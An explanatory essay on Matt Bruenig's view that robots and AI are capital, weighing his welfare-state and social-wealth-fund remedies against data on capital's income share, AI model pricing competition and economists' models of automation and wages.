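# Matt Bruenig on automation and who owns capital

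## The argument: robots are capital, and few people own capital

Matt Bruenig (born 1988) is an American lawyer and policy analyst who writes about poverty, welfare and inequality. He worked at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union rights, and in 2017 he founded People's Policy Project, a left-leaning, crowdfunded think tank. He is a socialist who wants the government to hold shares and other assets on behalf of everyone, while keeping markets and prices.

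Bruenig sees a robot or an AI system as capital, meaning wealth that earns a return, as a share or a building does. When machines take over work, part of the income that used to go to workers goes to whoever owns the machines, and most people own very little capital. His concern is therefore who owns the machines. His writing on automation is brief and scattered over about ten years, and much of it is about inequality in general, with automation as one example.

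### Two streams of income

Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, separated two kinds of effect AI might have. Direct effects are changes in production, education or leisure, such as students learning less because they use AI to cheat. Indirect effects are changes in who gets wealth, income and consumption. He thinks it is hard to plan for the direct effects because nobody can really predict them and each will probably need its own fix. His argument about ownership covers only the indirect effects. The Argument, an online magazine, published the essay on March 19, 2026, and reissued it free on September 7, Labor Day, as *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*.

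According to Bruenig, people in a capitalist economy receive income for their labor and as a return on the capital they own. Economists call both kinds of income factor payments, because labor and capital are the "factors" of production.

Both income streams have problems. Capital ends up, in Bruenig's words, "overwhelmingly concentrated in the hands of a small percentage of people", which he attributes to feedback loops. The most familiar is that people who receive returns on capital can use them to buy more. Labor income reaches many more people, but it's unreliable. Some jobs pay far more than others, a large part of the population can't work at any given time, and by his count Americans move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year.

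Bruenig claims that every worry about AI and distribution fits somewhere in this scheme. Job losses and pay gaps between workers are both problems in the labor stream. Job losses are an old problem, and he thinks AI might even narrow the pay gaps. Some kinds of cognitive work now pay much more than other work, and that premium could shrink if AI makes the ability to do them plentiful. He thinks the most dystopian scenarios concern the capital stream, where a few owners might collect what everyone else used to earn.

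### From the robot to its owner

If a warehouse pays a packer $40,000 a year and replaces him with a machine it leases for $30,000 a year, the $40,000 is no longer labor income. The machine's owner receives $30,000, spends some of it on maintenance and replacement, and keeps the rest as a return. The other $10,000 goes to the warehouse's shareholders as profit, or to its customers if competitors with the same machine force prices down.

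When a machine replaces a worker who packs boxes, the boxes still get packed and the worker is free to do something else, so total production can rise. But the worker's claim on that production came through a wage, and the worker has no claim on the machine.

Saying that a machine turns a wage into a return on capital is therefore a little too simple. Some of the wage goes to the people who build and repair machines, and some may reach the public as lower prices. Bruenig relies on this effect on prices in the 2026 essay, where he doubts that a handful of AI developers could charge enormous markups while so many rival models are on sale. Still, someone who lives on wages alone is more exposed than an owner of capital. The worker can lose the wage and get back only what comes through lower prices or a new job, while the owner collects income from the same change.

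If so, the same machine can hurt or help a packer, depending on whether the packer owns part of it. This is why the technology itself doesn't much worry Bruenig. He wrote that the solutions to inequality and insecurity already exist, and that "productive technologies make them easier to implement, not harder". A country that produces more has more to share. Whether it shares the gains is a political question, and he doesn't claim that automation settles it.

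Economists with other politics have made the same argument. The labor economist Richard Freeman made it in *Who owns the robots rules the world*, published by IZA World of Labor. He started with the standard reassurance from comparative advantage, that even if machines are better than people at every job, people will still find work where the machines' lead is smallest. Freeman accepted that people would still have jobs but replied that this doesn't settle what they would earn. If robots get the good jobs and people get the low-paid ones that remain, anyone who depends on labor income becomes poorer even while fully employed. Freeman wants the workers themselves to own the robots, while Bruenig favors public ownership.

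Paul Krugman, an economist who writes for a general audience, made a related point about the owners in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026). Workers and capitalists aren't two uniform classes, and capital in particular is very unevenly held, so a shift of income from labor to capital does more damage than it would if all capitalists were alike. Krugman was concerned with political power as well as income, because the money goes disproportionately to a small and extremely wealthy group that, in his view, already has too much influence. Bruenig's argument doesn't need this claim, but it would strengthen the case for spreading ownership.

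### How much income goes to owners

The figures Bruenig uses come from an older essay, *The UBI already exists for the 1%*, which was on Medium by January 2017. In it, Bruenig answered critics of a universal basic income (UBI), a cash payment to every individual in the country. The critics disliked income without work, and Bruenig replied that a great deal of it already exists as interest, rents and dividends. The socialist magazine Jacobin also published the essay, as *The Rich Already Have a UBI*.

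Bruenig's numbers come from the economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who study how all US national income is divided among the population. About 30% of that income goes to capital and 70% to labor. In 2015 the richest 1% of Americans received 20.2% of national income, with 10 percentage points coming as a return on what they owned and 10.2 from labor. They therefore received about a third of all capital income and about a seventh of all labor income.

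The ten points include some items that don't look much like free cash. One is housing rent, which in these statistics includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Another is the capital part of "mixed income", the earnings of people who work in a business they own. Bruenig took both out and still found 7.5% of national income going to the top 1% as equity income and interest. Since that group is one person in a hundred, its average member gets 7.5 times the country's average income without working for it, which is the "UBI" in Bruenig's title.

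*Massive Rise of Top Incomes Is Mostly Driven by Capital*, a People's Policy Project post from August 9, 2017, split the income gains of the top 1% between 1980 and 2014 into labor income (salaries and wages) and capital income (dividends, interest and rents). Most of the gain came from capital, and after 2000 all of it did. The post concluded that "if we care about inequality, we must confront capital".

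People's Policy Project returned to the point on November 18, 2017, in *Say It Together Top Incomes Are Being Driven by Capital*, a reply to a writer named Rothwell, who had traced top incomes to regulation in health care, finance and professional services. The think tank noted that the top 1%'s labor income had fallen over the latest 14 years of data. It also quoted the abstract of a paper Rothwell had cited, according to which the rise in top incomes "was first a labor income phenomenon" and became mostly a capital one from 2000. Because high pay drove the earlier part of the rise, ownership explains the more recent growth in top incomes much better than it explains the whole rise.

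The 2015 figures are old, and newer estimates of capital's share differ widely. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, a Tax Foundation analysis, DiSalvo and York consider the official Bureau of Labor Statistics series misleading. That series shows labor's share falling from nearly two-thirds in the 1950s to about half today. On DiSalvo and York's reading of the national accounts, capital gets between 17% and 24% of gross income, and labor's share is higher and steadier than in the official series. *No, the K-Shaped Economy Isn't Over*, a 2026 Platypus Economics newsletter, puts the owners' share at 46 cents of every dollar.

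Much of the gap comes from what each figure counts. The 30% Bruenig used is a share of national income, which excludes depreciation, the value that machines and buildings lose as they wear out. The official labor series divides by business output before depreciation is subtracted, so the share that doesn't go to labor includes money that only replaces old equipment. The figures of 30% in 2015 and 46% in 2026 therefore don't show a sixteen-point rise. The older figure is within the range of the newer ones and still gives a rough picture of who gets what.

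The size of capital's share of national income matters more for the remedy than for the diagnosis. If the share is 30% and is divided equally, each person gets 30% of the average income; if it is 17%, each gets 17%. Some of this income isn't available as cash, because it is rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves or profit that companies keep and reinvest.

There is much less dispute that capital is concentrated. Branko Milanovic, an economist who studies inequality, compared wages and income from capital for the Stone Center (2025) at the City University of New York. He used the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone gets the same) to 1 (one person gets everything). Wages in rich countries typically score about 0.55 to 0.6, counting people who earn nothing. Income from capital is much more unequal. Milanovic showed the United States and Germany and reported that the graph is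 almost identical for any rich country, which suggests that the pattern Bruenig describes is not limited to the United States.

### The arithmetic of ownership

One line of algebra holds the whole argument. A household's income is its wage plus its share of the country's capital times total capital income:

y = w + s × K

Here y is the household's income, w is its wage, s is its share of all capital, and K is the total income from capital. Automation can lower w and raise K, so whether a household gains depends on s.

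In a hypothetical country of 100 households, total income is 100. Capital gets 30 and labor gets 70, so the average wage is 0.70. The richest household owns a third of all capital and receives 10 from it. These proportions are close to Bruenig's figures for 2015, with one household representing the top 1%. If automation then raises total income to 120 and capital's share to half, capital and labor each get 60.

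The country becomes a fifth richer, but the income of a household that earns an average wage and owns no capital falls by a seventh, from 0.70 to 0.60. The richest household's capital income doubles, from 10 to 20.

The invented country could move half of each owner's capital into a public fund that pays every household the same dividend. Phenomenal World's *Wealth Begets Wealth* quoted Bruenig's proposal for a Social Wealth Fund for America, which would move wealth from the rich into a collective fund that everyone owns equally and pay its income out to all. After automation, the invented country's fund would earn 30 and pay each household 0.30.

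| Household | Before automation | After automation | Before, with the fund | After, with the fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average wage, no capital | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| No wage, no capital | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Richest household, besides any wage | 10 | 20 | 5.15 | 10.30 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, since a fund would raise the poorer households' income even without robots. With the fund in place, automation raises the wage-earning household's income from 0.85 to 0.90, because the wage still falls by 0.10 but the dividend rises by 0.15. The richest household also gains, and remains more than eleven times as rich as the wage earner on capital income alone.

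This household would avoid a loss if a fund held only a third of all capital, rather than half. Its wage falls by 0.10 while total capital income rises by 30, so it breaks even if it owns one three-hundredth of the country's capital, which is a third of an equal share. With such a fund, the household would have 0.80 both before and after automation. IndustryWeek's *Robot Takeover Matters Less If We're Shareholders* noted a practical advantage of this approach, which is that the government doesn't have to predict whether automation will hurt workers. If capital income rises, the dividend rises too.

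The example favors the argument by assuming that labor's share shrinks faster than total income grows, which makes wages fall. That need not happen. If automation had raised income to 150 instead of 120, labor's half would have given an average wage of 0.75, up from 0.70. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, proved that in a competitive economy further automation can raise wages even as it lowers labor's share, provided that the share starts above a level set by the amount of capital per worker. With income at 150, the household without capital is better off than before, and the richest household collects 25 from capital instead of 10. Automation has then harmed nobody in absolute terms, and the remaining complaint is inequality. Bruenig objects to inequality anyway, but readers who care only about whether workers end up poorer will need evidence that wages fall.

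The table also starts with the fund already in place and leaves out how the public came to own half the country's capital. A fund that bought its shares at market prices would have had to get the money from someone.

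## What he would do about lost wages and about capital income

Bruenig proposes separate remedies for lost wages and capital income. He wants welfare benefits and job help for people who lose wages, and he wants the public to own much of the country's capital and share the returns. He includes retraining among the remedies for lost wages and doesn't offer public ownership as a substitute for it. The two proposals are easy to confuse because he made them in different places. He proposed public ownership in a 2018 report that doesn't discuss automation, and his 2023 post on AI and job loss leaves public ownership out.

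### Lost wages

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Bruenig wrote a short People's Policy Project post about the fear that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would put many people out of work. He had heard the same worry about phasing out fossil fuels and about creating public health insurance, and he found it strange that people treat each case as a new problem. By his count, Americans go from employed in one month to unemployed in the next around 20 million times in a typical year. (His 2026 figure of more than 60 million is probably higher because it includes people who leave a job and don't look for another. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work.)

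Bruenig broke the problem into three stages. First, the worker's wage drops to zero, and Bruenig wants cash benefits to replace it. The worker may then struggle to find a job, especially if technology is shrinking the number of jobs he can do, so Bruenig wants the government to help with job search and retraining. Finally, the new job may pay less than the old one. For this he suggested "possibly" using wage insurance, which temporarily makes up some of the difference. If a packer who earned $40,000 finds a job at $28,000, a program that covers half the gap would pay him $6,000 a year until the benefit runs out.

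Bruenig called wage insurance "the conceptually clear answer" to a drop in pay, but it is the least tested item on his list. He said he didn't know of any country with a significant program. The United States has had a small one, for workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade.

He also asked ChatGPT which welfare programs could help people displaced by AI, and it gave much the same list, plus education grants and career counseling. He meant this to show how well known the answer is, but it's more a joke than evidence. The reply he printed introduces wage insurance with "as previously mentioned", so the idea may have come up earlier in the conversation.

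Retraining only works if there are jobs to retrain for, and Bruenig offered no evidence in the post on how often it succeeds. Unemployment benefits are similarly limited because governments usually design them to carry people from one job to the next. Monroe (2026) argued in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that if AI causes sweeping job losses, other policies will be needed as well. Bruenig's list is broader than unemployment insurance, but most of it still assumes that workers eventually find another job.

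Benefits also don't change who owns the machines. The packer gets a check, and the owner of the machine that replaced him keeps the machine's return, minus any tax he pays toward the check.

### Why a Nordic worker has less far to fall

Bruenig also argued in the 2023 post that the damage from losing a good job varies by country, depending on how far apart wages are and how much of what a person consumes depends on having a job. The Nordic countries have a small gap between high and low pay and a universal welfare state, which provides benefits and services to everyone regardless of job or income. He wrote that this makes it "mathematically difficult" for people to suffer a major cut in living standards by changing jobs, and that the opposite is true in the United States.

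In a hypothetical country, everyone works, half of them for $80,000 a year and half for $40,000. A worker who falls from the higher wage to the lower one loses 50% of his income. If the wages are $70,000 and $50,000 instead, he loses 29%. If the government then takes a third of all wages in tax and spends the money on equal benefits for everyone, worth $20,000 each, the better-paid worker has about $66,700 and the worse-paid one about $53,300, so the fall is 20%.

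This protection works partly by lowering the worker's starting income from $80,000 to about $66,700, so he has less to lose. Someone in a well-paid job that AI might take over may not want insurance with such a high premium. Bruenig wouldn't count this as a cost in the same way, since he wants a more equal society whether or not AI takes anyone's job. He wrote that a strong welfare state also "takes the financial sting out of" disability, old age and having children, and that the country needs one at all times.

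### A fund that owns capital for everyone

For capital income, Bruenig proposes a social wealth fund that would hold stocks, bonds, real estate and other assets and pay everyone an equal "social dividend". In the 2017 essay on the income of the top 1%, he called this the best way to provide a universal basic income, because the government wouldn't have to tax wages to pay for it.

He listed three ways to build up such a fund: "mandatory share issuances, wealth taxes, counter-cyclical asset purchases". A year later, in *Social Wealth Fund for America* (2018), Bruenig proposed a full design for a national fund called the American Solidarity Fund.

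In a mandatory share issue, a company creates new shares and gives them to the fund. If a company with 100 shares issues three more, the fund owns 3 of 103, or 2.9%. The company pays no cash and nobody has to sell shares, but the existing shareholders bear the cost because they own a smaller part of the same business.

Sweden came closest to trying this. In the 1970s the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that each year companies give union-run funds new stock worth 20% of company profits. He calculated that the funds would own most company stock after 25 years. In 1984 the government introduced a weaker version, in which regional funds bought shares with money from a tax on excess profits. The funds had bought 7% of Swedish company stock by 1991, when a conservative government came to power and stopped the program.

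Bruenig's American version would start with a one-time tax of 3% on the stock market value of companies, which they could pay in cash or in new shares. He added a long menu of other levies on capital, and gave figures for some of them:

| Levy | Rate | Rough yield at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-time tax on companies' market value | 3% | $1 trillion, once |
| Annual tax on companies' market value | 0.5% | $160 billion a year |
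| Tax on trades in stocks, bonds and derivatives | 0.002% to 0.2% | $120 billion a year |
| Tax on the largest firm that holds securities for investors | 0.1% | $54 billion a year |
| Ending tax breaks for homes, investments and pensions | n/a | $515 billion a year |

The $160 billion is the rate multiplied by the $32.1 trillion market value he used. He also wanted much higher taxes on inheritances and new taxes on mergers and on companies that list on the stock market. He did not estimate what these would raise.

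The yearly items in the table add up to about $850 billion, a little under 1% of the net worth of American households and nonprofits at the end of 2017. If the fund grew in step with private wealth and nobody changed their behavior to avoid the levies, the public would need nearly forty years to own a third of the country's wealth, the share that protected the wage-earning household in the earlier invented example. Higher inheritance taxes would speed this up, but the fund would still grow too slowly to protect someone who loses a job to AI in the next few years.

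The last item on the 2017 list, counter-cyclical purchases, means buying assets in a downturn, when they are cheap. In the 2018 report Bruenig developed the related idea of having the government borrow at low interest to buy stocks. Between 1990 and 2017, one-year government bonds paid an average of 3.17%, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 11.3%. He calculated that a fund borrowing $1 trillion each year would have made about $2.3 trillion over the period. He would have the fund hold back when interest rates or stock prices were especially high. He also suggested that the Federal Reserve, which creates money and mostly uses it to buy government bonds, could buy stocks instead, as the Bank of Japan has done.

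Average returns don't show the losses in years like 2008, when a fund like this would have lost hundreds of billions of dollars. Stocks return more than government bonds partly because their owners take that risk, which the public would take through the fund. Buying shares at market prices also spreads wealth less than a levy would. The sellers receive the full market value of their shares, so the public gains only if the shares later earn more than the government pays in interest.

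### Who would control it and what it would pay

Under Bruenig's plan, a company owned by the Treasury would manage the fund. Every citizen over 17 would get one share, which they couldn't sell and which would return to the fund when they died. Each year the fund would pay out about 4% of its average market value over the previous five years, so that a crash or a boom wouldn't change the dividend too much. If the fund had averaged $10 trillion, it would pay out $400 billion.

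Split among roughly 240 million adult citizens, that is about $1,700 each. Even a fund that held the entire net worth of households and nonprofits at the end of 2017, $98.7 trillion, would have paid each of them only about $16,500 a year, far less than the $40,000 the packer lost. Automation might make the fund more valuable, but the fund would still pay everyone the same dividend, whether or not they had lost a job, so Bruenig needs wage replacement as well.

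A public fund of this size would also have votes in most large companies. Bruenig wants the government to use them, under guidelines from the Treasury, and called leaving them unused "a serious mistake" because it would give rich shareholders total control. The economist Noah Smith, who wrote the IndustryWeek column on the fund, liked the idea but worried about competition. An investor who owns every company in an industry has little reason to want them to compete on price, and a government that depends on their profits might have even less. Smith doubted that giving up the votes would fully solve this and suggested several independent public funds whose managers are paid for performance. Bruenig's report offers no solution to this problem, and Smith's seems compatible with the rest of Bruenig's design.

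The argument that the fund would protect people against automation also came from Smith. He said Bruenig's New York Times article on the idea was about inequality and economic stability, and he thought Bruenig was underselling it. The 2018 report is also about inequality. In it, Bruenig pointed out that the top 1% of families already owned 33% of the country's wealth in 1962, compared with 40% in the latest figures he had. He was trying to fix a concentration of ownership much older than the current worry about AI.

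### Alaska and Norway

Bruenig's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund. Jay Hammond, the governor who created it, had earlier managed a small district where firms from Seattle took 97% of the salmon catch and preferred to hire outsiders, so residents got few of the jobs and little of the profit. Hammond proposed taxing the catch and investing the money to pay residents a dividend, but voters rejected the plan. As governor he tried again with oil. In 1976 Alaskans voted to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund, and the state has paid dividends since 1982.

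The fund held an unaudited $87.9 billion on July 31, 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Committed to Alaskans* (2026). The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists this year's payment as $1,200, including $200 of energy relief. Mark Sabbatini reported in the Juneau Independent that more than 600,000 people were due to receive it and that the extra $200 came from unexpectedly high oil revenue. The ordinary dividend was $1,000, the same as in 2025, when it was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

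The fund could pay much more. If it followed Bruenig's 4% rule and all the money went to dividends, each recipient would get over $5,000. But the state also uses the fund to pay for public services, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026) reported that most of the state's unrestricted general revenue now comes from it. The 2025 payment would have been about $3,800 under the older dividend formula, according to Fortune (2025).

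Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, told The Intercept (2018) that the dividend was "certainly the most popular political program in Alaska". Bruenig cited a poll in which 64% of residents preferred a new state income tax to a smaller dividend. Lawmakers have still kept the dividend below the amount set by the formula. In his own proposed fund, Bruenig wanted to give each citizen a formal share and a website to track its value, so that people would see the fund as theirs. That might make cuts harder, but Congress or the Treasury would still set the payout.

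The evidence on work is more encouraging. Bruenig cited a study by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, who found that the dividend did not affect overall employment, although more people worked part-time. But the payments are small, and a dividend large enough to live on could affect work differently.

By Bruenig's estimate, the Norwegian state held 59% of the country's wealth, or 76% excluding owner-occupied homes. He concluded that any country could do the same with enough will and competence. I put less weight on this example than he does, because Norway and Alaska both built their funds mainly from oil.

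 Neither had to take much from existing shareholders. Sweden did try that, on a modest scale, and the program lasted about seven years.

### Why he wouldn't slow automation down

In March 2017, when proposals for a robot tax were in the news, Ben Tarnoff asked Bruenig about them for a Guardian article. Tarnoff thought the idea was worth taking seriously, but Bruenig said governments shouldn't try to discourage automation, whatever else they do. He said making and using robots is "actually good for productivity" and objected only to the wealthy owning them.

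The earlier example of a country with 100 households shows when this is right. When a public fund owned half of all capital, automation left the wage-earning household better off, so a tax that kept the machines out would have cost it money. Without the fund, the same household lost income, and keeping the machines out would have prevented that loss. Bruenig's advice is therefore much easier to accept in a country that already shares capital income or has generous benefits. The United States has no national fund, and he considers its welfare state weak.

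His own levies could also slow automation somewhat. A tax on companies' market value lowers what investors earn from owning companies, so some of them might invest less, including in machines. The tax doesn't single out robots, though, so it gives a warehouse no special reason to keep a packer instead of leasing a machine. Bruenig didn't estimate the effect on investment in the 2018 report. It would be smaller for taxes on inheritances or existing wealth than for taxes investors expect to pay on every new project. That is a reason to prefer taxes on inheritances or existing wealth if the aim is to share the gains from automation without reducing them.

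## Will AI shift income to capital, and to whose capital?

In his 2026 essay, Bruenig accepted that AI will push some people out of work, at least for a time. He was much more doubtful that the companies with the most advanced models (he listed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI) will end up with a huge share of national income.

On job losses, Bruenig relied on his count of more than 60 million moves a year from work into joblessness. That count is a good reason to have benefits for people between jobs, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because in a normal year there are about as many moves from joblessness into work. If AI made new jobs harder to find, moves out of work could stay at 60 million a year while the number of people without a job kept rising.

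Bruenig thought AI might narrow pay gaps. If it does, it would also weaken the link between education and earnings, which in his view has helped make inequality look like a reward for merit. But the gaps could narrow entirely through lower pay at the top. If lawyers' pay fell, for example, a packer would gain only cheaper legal services.

### Can AI developers charge high prices?

A few developers could take a large part of national income only if they charged far more for the use of their models than it costs to run them. Bruenig found this implausible because customers can switch models so easily. OpenRouter, a service for switching between language models, offered 650 of them when he wrote. Many were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Companies compete to run these models for customers who lack a powerful enough computer. He considered some of them,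 including DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, as good as the best closed models or nearly so. He expected free models to remain available, partly because developers can use the leading models to help train them.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* contrasts the market for language models with Facebook, which people can't easily leave because their friends are there. A company that buys answers from a language model can change supplier by editing a setting. If the leading developers raised their prices together, many customers could move to a less capable open-weight model, which limits how much the developers can charge.

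The ceiling is lower when the open-weight models are better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the first closed model to reach the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has been a few months since at least 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

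These figures may make the open-weight models look slightly better than they are. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Raschka noted that labs may also have stronger models they haven't released.

Prices fit Bruenig's argument only partly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model went on sale in October at $2 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $10 per million of output. That was half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Half is a real discount, but Bruenig had written that open models cost "a small fraction" of the price of the leading ones. Other companies have been free to run Kimi K3.1 Pro since its weights were released on November 4, which could push its price down further.

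Some customers will pay double for a model that is a few months ahead. A law firm that can save an hour of a partner's time won't care much whether the answer costs ten cents or twenty. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, closed models make their money in high-end knowledge work, while open models spread more slowly through the rest of the economy.

Companies may also stop giving away models that cost so much to train. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson doubts that they will keep releasing competitive ones. If they stopped, the leading developers would still compete with one another, but three companies can keep prices up more easily than dozens can.

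### Anthropic's revenue and the owners of the chips

Anthropic's accounts partly support Bruenig. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, which looks like an effect of competition. The loss makes the business look weaker than it is, because it includes $2 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%, down from 19%.

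At that quarter's pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, less than 0.3% of US national income, which is more than $25 trillion. The company's expenses used up all of its revenue. But revenue grew 47% in that quarter, and two more years at the same rate would bring it to about $1.5 trillion a year, around 6% of today's national income. This is not a forecast, since growth had already slowed from 144% the quarter before. Still, growth this fast makes the developers' small share today poor evidence about their share in 2030.

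Much of Anthropic's money goes to the owners of chips and data centers. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, mostly on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion is due within 12 months. Anthropic also told investors that computing power bought on short contracts "currently costs significantly more" than computing power under its multi-year deals. If a shortage explains the higher price, whoever already owns the machines benefits.

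Cheap models can help chipmakers. A Letter a Day, a business newsletter, reported that Nvidia is investing $26 billion in open-weight models because each dollar of profit a closed developer extracts is a dollar that customers don't spend on chips. So Bruenig could be right about the developers and still worry too little about concentrated profits from AI.

It is less clear how much profit the chip and data center owners will keep. They have to pay for construction and electricity out of what Anthropic pays them, and high prices encourage others to build. If their profits did pile up, the remedies in Bruenig's essay would be more social ownership and "targeted corporate taxes" on industries where too much wealth accumulates.

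### Where the saved wages go

Suppose an insurer pays a claims clerk $60,000 a year, and an AI system can do the job with $5,000 of computing. A developer with no rivals could charge $59,000 and keep nearly all the savings. If many developers compete, the price falls toward $5,000 and the insurer saves about $55,000. The insurer's shareholders keep those savings unless competition forces it to pass them on to customers.

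The clerk loses the same $60,000 in every case. Competition between AI developers therefore makes it less likely that they will grow enormously rich, but it doesn't stop income from moving to owners of capital in general. Whether that shift happens depends partly on competition among the firms that use AI, such as insurers.

### How more machines change capital's share

Competition determines which owners profit. Whether owners as a group get a larger share of income also depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In an example from Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is about 2.

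When a country adds machines, each one usually earns less than before. Capital's share rises only if the number of machines grows faster than the return on each one falls. In a hypothetical country with a total income of 100, capital receives 30 and labor 70. The country then doubles its capital while its workforce and technology stay the same. The standard formula with a constant elasticity gives these results:

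| Elasticity of substitution | Total income | Capital's share | Total wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the doubling | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 0.5 | 118 | 18% | 97 |
| 1 | 123 | 30% | 86 |
| 2 | 126 | 38% | 79 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 130 | 46% | 70 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of machines reduces the total income from them, because there aren't enough workers to make good use of them. With an elasticity of 2, the machines remain useful and capital's share grows, but total wages still rise from 70 to 79. Total wages fail to rise only in the last row, where they stay the same.

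The table covers only the effect of having more machines. Technology that lets machines take over tasks from people is a separate change, and it can lower wages. The earlier example of the country with 100 households involved this second kind of change.

### Would owners end up with everything?

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argued that the elasticity has been below one and that advanced AI will push it above one. They cited a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital doesn't easily replace labor in the US economy. Autor and Kausik estimated the US elasticity at 0.92. At that value, doubling capital in the example would lower its share of income from 30% to just under 29%.

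Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, gave the example of hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. So far, each new investment has made existing capital less valuable and workers more valuable, which has limited the gains of capital owners. Robots that can build and operate other robots wouldn't need workers, so they would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to their owners would eventually approach 100%.

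Trammell and Patel also looked at who owns the kinds of capital that would gain. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. Among the poorer half, about half of all wealth is real estate, usually a home, and a cheap house doesn't help produce robots or AI. Stocks should do much better, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. The fastest gains may come from private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

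If Bruenig's proposed fund got most of its assets from publicly traded companies, it could miss the years when an AI company grows fastest. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had already grown twelvefold in a year while the company was still preparing its first public sale of shares. The fund would also need a way to get shares in private companies.

Albrecht found it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but objected to the conclusion that the share will approach 100%. For labor's share to fall to nearly nothing, machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to keep growing without limit. Unlimited growth would require investors to keep earning enough to make saving worthwhile, however many machines already existed. A shortage of land or energy could prevent that.

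Albrecht also expected rapid progress to hold back investment, because better models make existing robots lose value faster. If savers want a 5% return and a $100,000 robot loses 10% of its value in a year, the robot has to earn $15,000 that year to be worth buying. If a better model arrives and the robot loses 40%, it has to earn $45,000. In Albrecht's middle scenario, capital's share of income might reach 50%, 60% or even 70% and then level off.

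A capital share of 50% would already matter a great deal to Bruenig's argument. In the earlier example, a rise from 30% to 50% made a household with an average wage and no capital poorer. Albrecht's point about taxes is a bigger problem for Bruenig. Albrecht argued that while workers still matter to production, taxing capital hurts them, because people invest less and workers then have less equipment. In the table, with an elasticity of 1, doubling capital raised total wages from 70 to 86, so a tax that prevented the doubling would have cost workers that gain. This is another reason for Bruenig to build his fund from inheritances and existing wealth as far as he can.

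### Work that people want from people

There may be some work that robots can't take over however capable they become, because customers want a person to do it. A concert is an example. Trammell examined this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research organization, and gave a simple formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

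Here K is the quantity of things machines provide and L is the quantity of human work. The consumer can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from what machines provide, but only up to 1 from human work. Once he has plenty of what machines make, though, more of it adds almost no satisfaction, and its price collapses. If L stays at 1, labor's share of spending rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. So even a mild taste for human work could in principle leave workers with nearly all the income.

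Trammell doubted it would happen. Other things besides human work will stay scarce, such as natural beaches and products under patent, and their owners could collect the money instead. Armies and advertisers will want more machines as long as their rivals keep buying them. Human work also takes up the customer's time. Someone at a concert gives up an hour of whatever else machines can offer by then, so many people might not go even if the ticket were free.

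The essay concluded that labor's share will probably fall toward zero in the long run. Trammell described the reasoning as "a collection of arguments of varying rigor", and it depends heavily on guesses about future tastes. He pointed out that labor's share could stay high because a few top entertainers earn fortunes, which would not help a packer or a claims clerk. In the United States today, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP, so this work would have to grow enormously to support everyone else.

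### Can wages rise while labor's share falls?

Wages can rise while labor's share falls, as the earlier example with an income of 150 showed, and Autor and Kausik argued that this is normal in rich countries. They estimated that in all twelve countries they studied, labor's share is above the level that would maximize wages, so further automation should raise the average wage. For the United States, they found that a 1% fall in the share, from 60% to 59.4% for example, goes with a 2.4% rise in wages, which would require output per hour to rise by about 3.4%. They attributed about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

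A serious weakness of these estimates is that they depend on the unit used to measure capital, which a real effect can't do. The formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, in dollars, and the US result implies that this figure is in the low hundreds. Measured in thousands of dollars, the figure would be below one and its logarithm negative, so the main term in the formula would predict that wages fall. It's still true that wages can rise while labor's share falls, but the claim that twelve countries are in this position is much less secure.

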